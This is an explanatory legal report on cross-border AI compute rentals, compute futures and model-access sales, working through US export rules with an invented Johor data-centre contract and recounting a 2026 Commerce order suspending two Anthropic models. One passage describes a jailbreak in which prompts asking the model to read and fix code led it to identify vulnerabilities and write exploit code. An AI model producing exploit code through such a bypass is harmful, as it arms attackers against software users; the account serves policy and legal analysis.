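# Enforceability of AI compute and model-access trades across jurisdictions

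## What is traded and what enforceable means

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Companies buy it as hardware or rent it, either by the hour or as a reserved block of chips. Model access is the right to use someone else's AI model, usually through the provider's network interface (its API) and sometimes by receiving the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Both trades routinely cross borders. A developer in one country may run its models on chips located in a second country and owned by a company from a third, and each of the three countries can regulate the deal. The United States can also regulate it, since it claims continuing authority over most advanced AI chips wherever they end up. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the American controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

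Calling a compute or model-access trade "enforceable" can mean that the contract binds the parties, that public law allows them to carry it out, that a court or arbitral tribunal would grant a remedy for breach, or that the winner could then collect. A trade may meet only some of these conditions, and which ones it meets depends largely on what the parties are trading.

### Four kinds of trade

The simplest trade is the sale of chips, alone or built into servers, in which the hardware itself crosses the border. Once the buyer has paid and installed it, the seller can refuse repairs, spare parts and software updates, but usually cannot turn the machine off. Governments have more power over the hardware. They can refuse a licence before shipment, and US controls continue after delivery. Under BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*,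 a US-origin item stays subject to the EAR however many times its owners resell it. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), General Prohibition 10 also forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A bank or repair firm may therefore have to refuse to finance or service a server that it knows is linked to a violation.

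In a rental, the chips stay where they are and only data crosses the border. The customer sends code and data over a network to a remote data centre and gets the results back. Rental contracts can include multi-year commitments, minimum spending, prepayments and take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, according to Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026). The supplier may be a giant cloud company or a specialist that rents out GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Some customers instead own or lease their servers and place them with a colocation operator, which provides the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider can cut off a customer by revoking its logins, while a colocation operator can cut the power, though it may not know whose work it is stopping. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research,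 makes that last point in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), and adds that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

Cross-border rental grew partly because, by the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could no longer lawfully buy the most advanced chips. They could apparently still rent time on the same chips elsewhere, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres went up in neighbouring countries to serve them. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts Malaysia's data-centre and cloud investment at RM123.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That figure covers the whole sector, and only some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. Since 19 November 2026, the larger rentals of this kind have required an American licence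 under the BIS interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the remote access rule).

A developer's power to cut off model access depends on how much it hands over. A customer with direct access sends prompts to the developer's servers and receives outputs. The weights stay with the developer, which can end the service by disabling the account. A reseller adds a second contract and a second party that can end the service. The customer ordinarily has a contractual claim only against the reseller, and it loses service if the developer cuts the reseller off, perhaps over something another customer did. A licence of weights is closer to a sale, because the file crosses the border and the customer runs it on its own or rented chips. The licensor can terminate the licence, but the copy still works, and whoever supplies the chips is then best placed to stop it. American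 regulations used to list the weights of the most powerful closed models as a separate controlled item. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the remote access rule removed that entry.

The newest trade is the compute future, a contract on the rental price of a chip that is settled in cash, with no compute delivered. At expiry, the buyer receives the difference if the market price is above the agreed price and pays it if the market price is below. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out terms for one future on Nvidia's H100 chip and one on the newer B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for a twelfth of a year, and traders could fix prices up to 36 months ahead.

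CME, the Chicago exchange operator, planned to open trading in compute futures on 5 October 2026, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, extended its review. UDN's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing a Financial Times report, put the delay at 60 days or more. In August the CFTC had raised concerns that traders might manipulate prices, because GPU rental rates are opaque and a few suppliers control them. The review now runs to 8 January 2027. Similar futures began trading on 3 December 2026 on a venue supervised by the Cypriot securities regulator, as the technology firm Perpetuals.com announced in *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026). Eligible traders can therefore trade compute futures in Cyprus before CME can offer them in Chicago.

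Only money crosses a border when compute futures are traded, and the regulator, the venue or the publisher of the price index can interrupt the trade. Holding a future does not secure any chips. *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) reports that the Cypriot contracts settle against an estimate of the US rental rate for a year of reserved capacity. A developer that loses its chips in Malaysia would receive nothing from these contracts unless the US rate also rose.

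### The running example

The running example is a contract between two invented companies. A Singapore company, the provider, has 800 Nvidia B200 chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. It rents 300 of them for three years to the customer, the Singapore subsidiary of an AI developer headquartered in China. The customer also has an option on 64 more. The two companies signed in June 2026, five months before the remote access rule. They chose English law and arbitration seated in Singapore. The assumed price is US$3 per chip-hour, with the first year payable in advance.

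Because the chips are reserved, the customer pays for every hour of the year:

300 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 = $7,884,000 a year.

The provider therefore holds almost $7.9 million before it supplies any compute. If the customer exercises its option, the 64 extra chips cost another $1,681,920 a year and bring its total to 364.

Three dollars an hour is well below the market rate. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* gave the going rate for a B200 in October 2026 as about $5.86 an hour, citing Silicon Data, the firm behind the index that CME chose. At that rate the same 300 chips would cost roughly $15.4 million a year, so a customer that lost this contract would pay about $7.5 million a year more to replace it. Prices also fall. The hourly rate for an H100 reached $8 in early 2024 and dropped below $2 in late 2025. Swings this large may lead either side to regret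 its price, which would give it a motive to argue that the contract was unlawful from the start.

The customer is a restricted-country company, which in this report means one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. US regulations list the embargoed countries, including China, as Country Group D:5.

### Which law applies to what

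The governing law of the example contract is English law, so arbitrators use it to interpret the contract and judge whether it is valid. Neither company is English and no chip is in England, but commercial parties often pick a third country's law because both sides know it and it is neither side's own. The seat of the arbitration, its legal home, is Singapore, so Singapore's courts supervise the arbitrators. These choices don't bind regulators. Two companies can agree that English law determines whether the customer owes rent, but their agreement cannot remove the authority of BIS or the Malaysian trade ministry over the chips.

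The place of performance is the country where the contract requires someone to do something, and one contract can have several. Here the provider must run the chips in Malaysia. The customer must pay in dollars, perhaps into a bank account in Singapore, and the payment will probably pass through a bank in the United States. The place of performance matters when a party pleads foreign illegality, the defence that performance breaks the law of a state other than the one whose law governs the contract.

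Under American export law, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines the country of export by destination, regardless of stops on the way, so chips that fly from California to Johor through Singapore count as an export to Malaysia. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, such as when the provider moves a rack of servers from Johor to Jakarta.

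A transfer (in-country) takes place inside one foreign country, and its definition has shifted. BIS guidance last updated in 2015 describes it as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another. The regulation's 2016 wording, in BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is broader and defines it as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same country. A chip can therefore undergo a transfer without leaving its rack, and the remote access rule builds on that idea. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can need fresh authorisation if the use of their capacity changes.

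These rules are extraterritorial, meaning a state applies them to conduct outside its territory. The American rules attach to the item, wherever it is. They cover chips made in the United States, foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and some foreign-made products whose makers relied on particular American technology, software or equipment. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen "foreign direct product" rules of the last type, which can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. BIS can therefore claim authority over a Singapore company that rents chips in Malaysia to another Singapore company, and over the operator of the building that houses the chips. Even before the remote access rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* warned that non-US operators who only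 host a tenant's servers might face liability, because the controls stay with the hardware permanently.

A host state such as Malaysia has its own rules, including the Strategic Trade Act 2010 and, since July 2025, further requirements on the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The Jakarta Post reported that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, advised operators in November 2026 that the American rule was already in force, although his ministry had issued no official notice and was still seeking clarification from Washington. Morgan Lewis cautions that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them.

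### Four meanings of enforceable

Contract law determines whether a contract is valid between the parties, so a deal can fail even if no regulator objects to it. Compute contracts often forbid the customer to assign them without the provider's written consent, and Mayer Brown finds that they typically treat an assignment without consent as void. If a Danish company renting chips in Norway sells such a contract to a Swedish company without asking the provider, the buyer has no contract with the provider, even if export rules allow the sale. The provider can then turn the buyer away or charge it the current price.

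Since November 2026, overseas data centres that supply Chinese-owned customers with substantial computing power may need authorisation to continue under a US export control rule, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Certain existing arrangements have 90 days to obtain a licence, but it is unclear which ones qualify. The rule did not change the terms of the contracts. If it applies to the running example, English law determines what happens to the customer's signed three-year agreement, but BIS decides whether the provider may keep supplying the compute.

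Regulators can also treat a deal as illegal under public law after the parties have carried it out. Since October 2023, American rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Many companies thought this covered only chips being shipped to such an entity. In the preamble to the remote access rule, BIS states that the requirement always covered more, including chips in third countries where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with over half of the computing capacity. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies in violation to disclose it voluntarily. The National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive. The customer and provider have already fulfilled some of these rentals, but on BIS's reading someone broke the law by supplying the chips.

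A claimant with a valid contract may still not get the remedy it wants. If the provider in the running example switches off the 300 chips after four months and the customer proves a breach, arbitrators would be reluctant to order the provider to run chips without a licence it needs. But they might order it to repay the unused eight months of the advance ($5,256,000) or to pay damages for the more expensive replacement. The contract may also reduce the award, because many service agreements compensate for downtime with service credits, which are deductions from later bills. Mayer Brown warns that ordinary credits may be inadequate when a provider fails to deliver reserved capacity.

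Collection depends on where the loser keeps its assets. Suppose the customer stops paying in the second year and the provider wins an award for the full $7,884,000. If the Singapore subsidiary has only an office lease and an empty bank account, and its parent in China never signed a guarantee, the provider has a valid award but no assets to collect from. Payment in advance protects the provider during the first year because it already has the money and can shut off the chips, so the customer would be the one that needed a tribunal.

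## Checking whether a compute deal needs a licence

Before the provider in Johor considers remedies, it has to find out whether it may supply the chips. As of early December 2026, three American licence requirements could apply to its contract. One depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies to restricted-country companies, an older one on whether such a company is the data centre's main user, and the third on the country where the chips are.

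### How rental came under export control

American chip controls began with hardware, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions a year later to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military. Under the 2023 rule, sellers have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A seller therefore needs a licence to deliver these chips to a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary.

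Renting compute looked different because BIS had earlier advised that a company providing computational capacity was outside the EAR, as it sent the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited. On that view, a customer in Shanghai could log in to a server in Johor without anyone exporting anything to China.

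In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes quotas of 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which a government could double by giving the United States certain assurances. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. BIS also warned that supplying data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for prohibited weapons or military-intelligence uses.

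This left some doubt about the 2023 requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6, as part of the worldwide licence system that BIS then declined to enforce. Companies asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 BIS replied that it was still enforcing it. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS also conceded that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance.

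The remote access rule followed in November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to restricted-country companies. The text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. BIS reasons that these companies already need a licence to acquire the chips, and that remote access could let them train models useful for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing chip control. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

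### Counting the compute

Under the new requirement in § 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, restricted-country companies with access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

The first check is whether the requirement covers the hardware. It applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and associated software and technology. BIS lists the chips and servers under entries 3A090 and 4A090 and some related entries ending in ".z". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement does not cover high-bandwidth memory, listed as 3A090.c. Building an American chip into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because a reexporter that knows of the restricted use cannot rely on the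 EAR's usual exemption for products with little American content.

The location test covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in the National Law Review (2026), points out that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, because they have never left the country. The customer in the running example could therefore rent any number of B200s in Texas without a licence under § 744.24.

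TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. The starting point is the manufacturer's figure for the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. BIS's formula doubles that rate, in trillions per second, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

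2 × 2,250 × 8 = 36,000 TPP.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. BIS did not translate its threshold into numbers of chips, but the National Law Review did:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

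In the running example, the customer rents 300 B200s and has an option on 64 more:

300 × 36,000 = 10,800,000, which is below the threshold.

364 × 36,000 = 13,104,000, which is above it.

The option therefore takes the contract over the threshold at the 34th extra chip. If the contract allows partial exercise, the customer can take 33 chips and keep the total at 11,988,000. The provider would then forgo rent on the other 31, which is $814,680 a year at the agreed price.

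Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP, regardless of how long they are rented. Renting out 334 B200s for one day therefore exceeds the threshold, while renting out 300 for three years does not.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, suppliers could have sent a customer 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. But the older allowance limited shipments to one customer in a year, while the new threshold limits how much computing power a data centre makes available to restricted-country companies, however long ago the chips arrived.

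An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between "linked data centres", because the calculation counts them together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Suppose the provider also had a site in Batam, Indonesia, where the same customer rented 50 B200s, and the provider's software moved jobs between the two sites. The customer would then have access to 350 chips, or 12,600,000 TPP. If the sites had the same owner but ran separately, they would probably not count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

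### Whose compute counts

Only compute for restricted-country companies counts towards the threshold. Country Group D:5 has 22 members, and for these purposes China includes Hong Kong. The customer in the running example is a restricted-country company because its parent is Chinese, so all 300 of its chips count.

It is less clear how the licence requirement treats minority investment. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the affected customers as including companies owned or controlled from the listed countries, but BIS's own summary of the requirement refers only to headquarters. Ownership and control appear in the rule's instructions on customer checks, which BIS included to stop companies from avoiding the requirement through restructurings and spin-offs. A Singapore start-up with a large Chinese shareholder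 but no Chinese parent may therefore fall outside the requirement, but its data centre operator still has to ask who owns it.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a data centre must add together the compute it rents to different restricted-country companies. Suppose a second such company, unrelated to the first, rents 40 of the provider's B200s. Together the two tenants have 340 chips, or 12,240,000 TPP, which is over the threshold. If they are counted separately, they have 10,800,000 and 1,440,000 TPP, and neither needs a licence because of the other's chips.

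BIS's explanation of the rule supports both readings. One sentence refers to computing power supplied "to or for an entity", and the next to volumes of compute supplied "to companies". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to a single company. WilmerHale describe BIS as counting the access that "companies" receive at a data centre, which suggests a combined total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that the rule does not clearly settle the matter, and advise companies to find a way to measure total TPP across all their customers.

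Both readings have odd results. If BIS looks at each company separately, a data centre could rent 300 B200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese developers, 3,000 chips in all, without a licence. If BIS adds the companies together, serving a small tenant could become unlawful because of another company's contract that the tenant knows nothing about. The combined total fits the rule's purpose somewhat better, since the rule is meant to limit restricted-country companies' access to large amounts of compute. Until BIS clarifies the point, the provider would be wise to treat 333 B200s as the limit for all its restricted-country tenants together.

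### What the supplier has to know

The licence requirement applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking about it.

The rule also requires a company selling servers to a foreign data centre to obtain enough information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks to show BIS, including whether those checks cover direct and indirect ownership by people or companies in restricted countries. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, that is a red flag. Unless the seller resolves it before going ahead, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

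Suppose the provider in Johor orders another 100 servers, and the manufacturer asks who its tenants are. If the provider replies that its confidentiality agreements prevent it from saying, the manufacturer would have to treat the sale as needing a licence under § 744.24, even if every tenant was Japanese. The provider can avoid this only by getting its tenants' permission to disclose enough about them.

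A data centre may need to know about more than its direct customer. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble extends the control to compute rented by an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted-country company, helps train them, or merely provides models to such a company. If a Korean software firm rented 400 B200s in Johor to train a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen, the data centre would need to consider both companies. It would probably learn of the carmaker only by asking, and many existing contracts don't require the customer to answer.

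The licence requirement can also arise long after delivery, because a change of use counts as a transfer (in-country). Whoever makes the change needs the licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. In the running example, if the customer exercised its whole option in January 2027, the provider would need a licence before giving the customer access to the last 31 chips, even though they had been in Johor for months. A supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use needs BIS's authorisation, as Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains.

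No licence is needed under § 744.24 if the data centre supplies the compute only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system must exist only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content to users. A Chinese shopping app could rent 364 B200s to decide which shoes to show its customers, but could not also use them for a model that writes product descriptions, because the exemption excludes systems that generate new content. The customer in the running example develops general AI models, so the exemption does not apply.

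If the provider needs a licence, no EAR licence exception is available, and BIS decides applications case by case. Even if a provider correctly calculates that it doesn't need a licence, BIS can send it a letter requiring one for particular items because they present an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted data-centre use.

### The main-user test and the five-country requirement

The control that dates from 2023, in § 744.23, has no TPP threshold. On BIS's interpretation, it applies if a restricted-country company buys the chips or is the data centre's primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total compute. The customer's share of the provider's 800 B200s is easy to calculate:

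300 ÷ 800 = 37.5%.

364 ÷ 800 = 45.5%.

Neither figure exceeds 50 percent. The customer would need 401 chips to become the primary user, and the contract would cross the 12 million threshold well before that. But the customer's share also depends on how many chips the provider has. If the provider sold 250, the customer's original 300 would be 54.5 percent of the remaining 550.

The two tests apply to different kinds of data centre. A small facility that rents 11 of its 20 B200s to a Chinese company supplies only 396,000 TPP, far below the new threshold, but it has to consider the older control because the company is its primary user. A facility that rents 400 of its 10,000 B200s to a Chinese company has to consider the new control, because those chips supply 14,400,000 TPP even though they are just 4 percent of its compute.

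The final requirement depends on the destination. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their intended use. BIS says these countries pose an unacceptable risk of chips being diverted to buyers who could not get them lawfully. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight list a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

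Suppliers do not need the five-country licence to ship to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in the United States, provided that the suppliers report the shipments to BIS each month. The provider in the running example is Singaporean and would not qualify. Its existing 800 chips arrived before the requirement began, but it would need a licence to bring in another rack. A company that bought some of its servers and kept them in Malaysia would also need one. An American cloud company nearby could receive the same rack without a licence. However, § 744.24 applies to American companies' foreign data centres as it does to anyone else's.

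The five-country requirement is less clear for a provider that reassigns chips from one tenant to another. A transfer (in-country) includes a change of end user. If a remote tenant is an end user, the provider might need a licence to give a single B200 in Johor to a new tenant, even a Japanese one. BIS's interpretation of § 744.23 refers to a "remote end user", which gives this reading some support. But BIS probably did not intend this reading, because most changes of tenant in Malaysia would then need a licence anyway, making the 12 million threshold almost pointless there.

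### Arrangements that were already running

The remote access rule has no general exemption for existing contracts. Under § 744.24(b)(3), a data centre that was providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted-country companies before publication, and is to continue doing so, must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date or "face future export restrictions". Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by then, and that a pending application is not enough.

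BIS did not define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the 12 million threshold, but points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The main prohibition applies to exports, reexports and transfers, and an operator that continues to serve the same tenant on the same chips does not obviously do any of these. The penalty, "future export restrictions", is equally vague. It could mean that BIS would stop the data centre from receiving more chips, which would hurt a growing operator much more than one that had finished building.

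In the running example, the provider's position depends heavily on when the customer exercises its option. On 19 November the customer was renting 300 chips, which is below the threshold. If the provider has no other restricted-country tenants, it can apparently continue supplying those chips without a licence under § 744.24. The 90 days do not cover the extra 64 chips, because the provider was not supplying them before publication. If the customer had exercised its option in October, the provider would already have been supplying 13,104,000 TPP and would have until 17 February to get a licence. If instead a second restricted-country tenant had been renting 40 chips since the summer, the provider would face the same deadline if BIS adds tenants together, and no deadline if it does not.

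A separate, shorter concession allowed hardware already in transit on 19 November to continue under the previous rules if it arrived within 30 days, by 19 December.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up compute. Holland & Knight and Jones Day, both writing on 1 December, described the rule as BIS had published it, with no amendment.

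### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS takes its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that the remote access rule appears to expand that power, because BIS is now regulating a service that companies outside the United States provide, as well as the export of goods. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the bill passed the House partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's powers over cloud computing, but the bill did not become law.

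BIS's answer lies partly in the drafting of section 744.24, which requires a licence to move or transfer a chip and does not directly prohibit renting out compute. The rental matters because it is how the chip will be used. Export controls have long depended on end use, so BIS's position is fairly strong when a manufacturer ships new servers to a data centre that it knows will serve a large Chinese tenant. Its position is weaker when the chips stay in their racks and only the tenant changes, because BIS then has to rely on treating that change as a transfer. The 90-day provision looks weakest, because it can apply when the chips, the tenant and the use have all stayed the same.

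Lawyers object more strongly to BIS's position that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. BIS relies on the words "for an entity". It argues that a company that exports chips to Malaysia so that a Chinese developer can use most of them has exported them for that developer. This reading is natural enough when someone builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant. But the National Law Review observes that the 2023 rule did not expressly say that supplying compute as a service counted, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

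BIS's record gives companies several arguments that they don't need a licence. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. In May 2025 it described training models for Chinese companies as a red flag for military uses, an oddly mild warning if the larger rentals already needed a licence. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS summarised the 2023 requirement as covering exports "to" restricted-country entities, and let data-centre operators carry on for the time being. None of this prevents BIS from adopting a broader interpretation now, but it would help a company argue that it did not know it was breaking the rules.

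The provider in the running example faces little risk on this point, because the customer has never had more than 37.5 percent of its compute. An operator that opened a 500-chip site in 2024 and rented 300 chips to the same customer would have supplied 60 percent of its compute to that customer. On BIS's interpretation, whoever exported those chips knowing of the plan would have needed a licence, and the operator would now have to decide whether to report a rental it may have believed was lawful.

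## Checking whether model access may be sold abroad

The customer in the running example may want to buy access to an American AI model as well as chips. If the developer runs the model in US data centres, the licence requirement for chip rental does not apply, but other rules might prevent the sale. American export controls can cover the model itself. The US government also reviews powerful new models before release and can ask a developer to limit who can use them. The developer's terms exclude many foreign customers, and the customer's country may regulate what a foreign developer supplies there.

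Most sales of model access need no US export licence, because BIS no longer lists closed models as controlled items. US sanctions can still bar sales to particular customers, and sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud services. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single model without changing its published rules, as it first did in June 2026.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

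The American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

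On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, published by Cyber Security News, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and that Anthropic needed an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere. Foreign nationals included anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as companies incorporated elsewhere. A bank in Paris therefore lost access, as did Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

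Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak (a method of bypassing safeguards). The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

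The government's side described something more serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no technical evidence against it.

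The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic, by letter, to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

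Mythos 5 did not return as widely as Fable 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July it was still limited to approved US institutions, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. A Japanese bank could therefore buy Fable 5 that month but not Mythos 5, even though the export controls on both had ended.

### Whether using a model is an export

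Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. Section 744.22 of the EAR covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22 fits the order badly because Commerce restricted people of every foreign nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

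A bigger legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a user abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to it. The weights are the easiest of these to treat as technology. Sending them abroad is an export, and giving them to a foreign employee in California can be a "deemed export" to that employee's home country. But someone using the model over an API never receives the weights.

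A model's answers might also count as "technology" under the EAR, which defines the term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If a model explained to a user in Minsk how to build a controlled hacking tool, the reply could be an export. On this theory, BIS could require a licence for certain replies. The theory is a much weaker basis for banning all foreign use of the model, because most foreign users want help with spreadsheets or ordinary code.

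According to the Harvard Law Review, model access alone is probably not a deemed export under the EAR. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on many of the first model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make model access a release.

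This comparison helps foreign users inside the United States more than those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Users abroad can argue more simply that Anthropic sends them answers, not the program.

The government also has a reasonable case. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, but notes that export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to American software services. The argument against treating all access as an export looks stronger on the text of the existing rules.

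Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. Legal doubts about an order are little help to a customer during a suspension, since Anthropic switched the models off within hours even though it thought the order was wrong.

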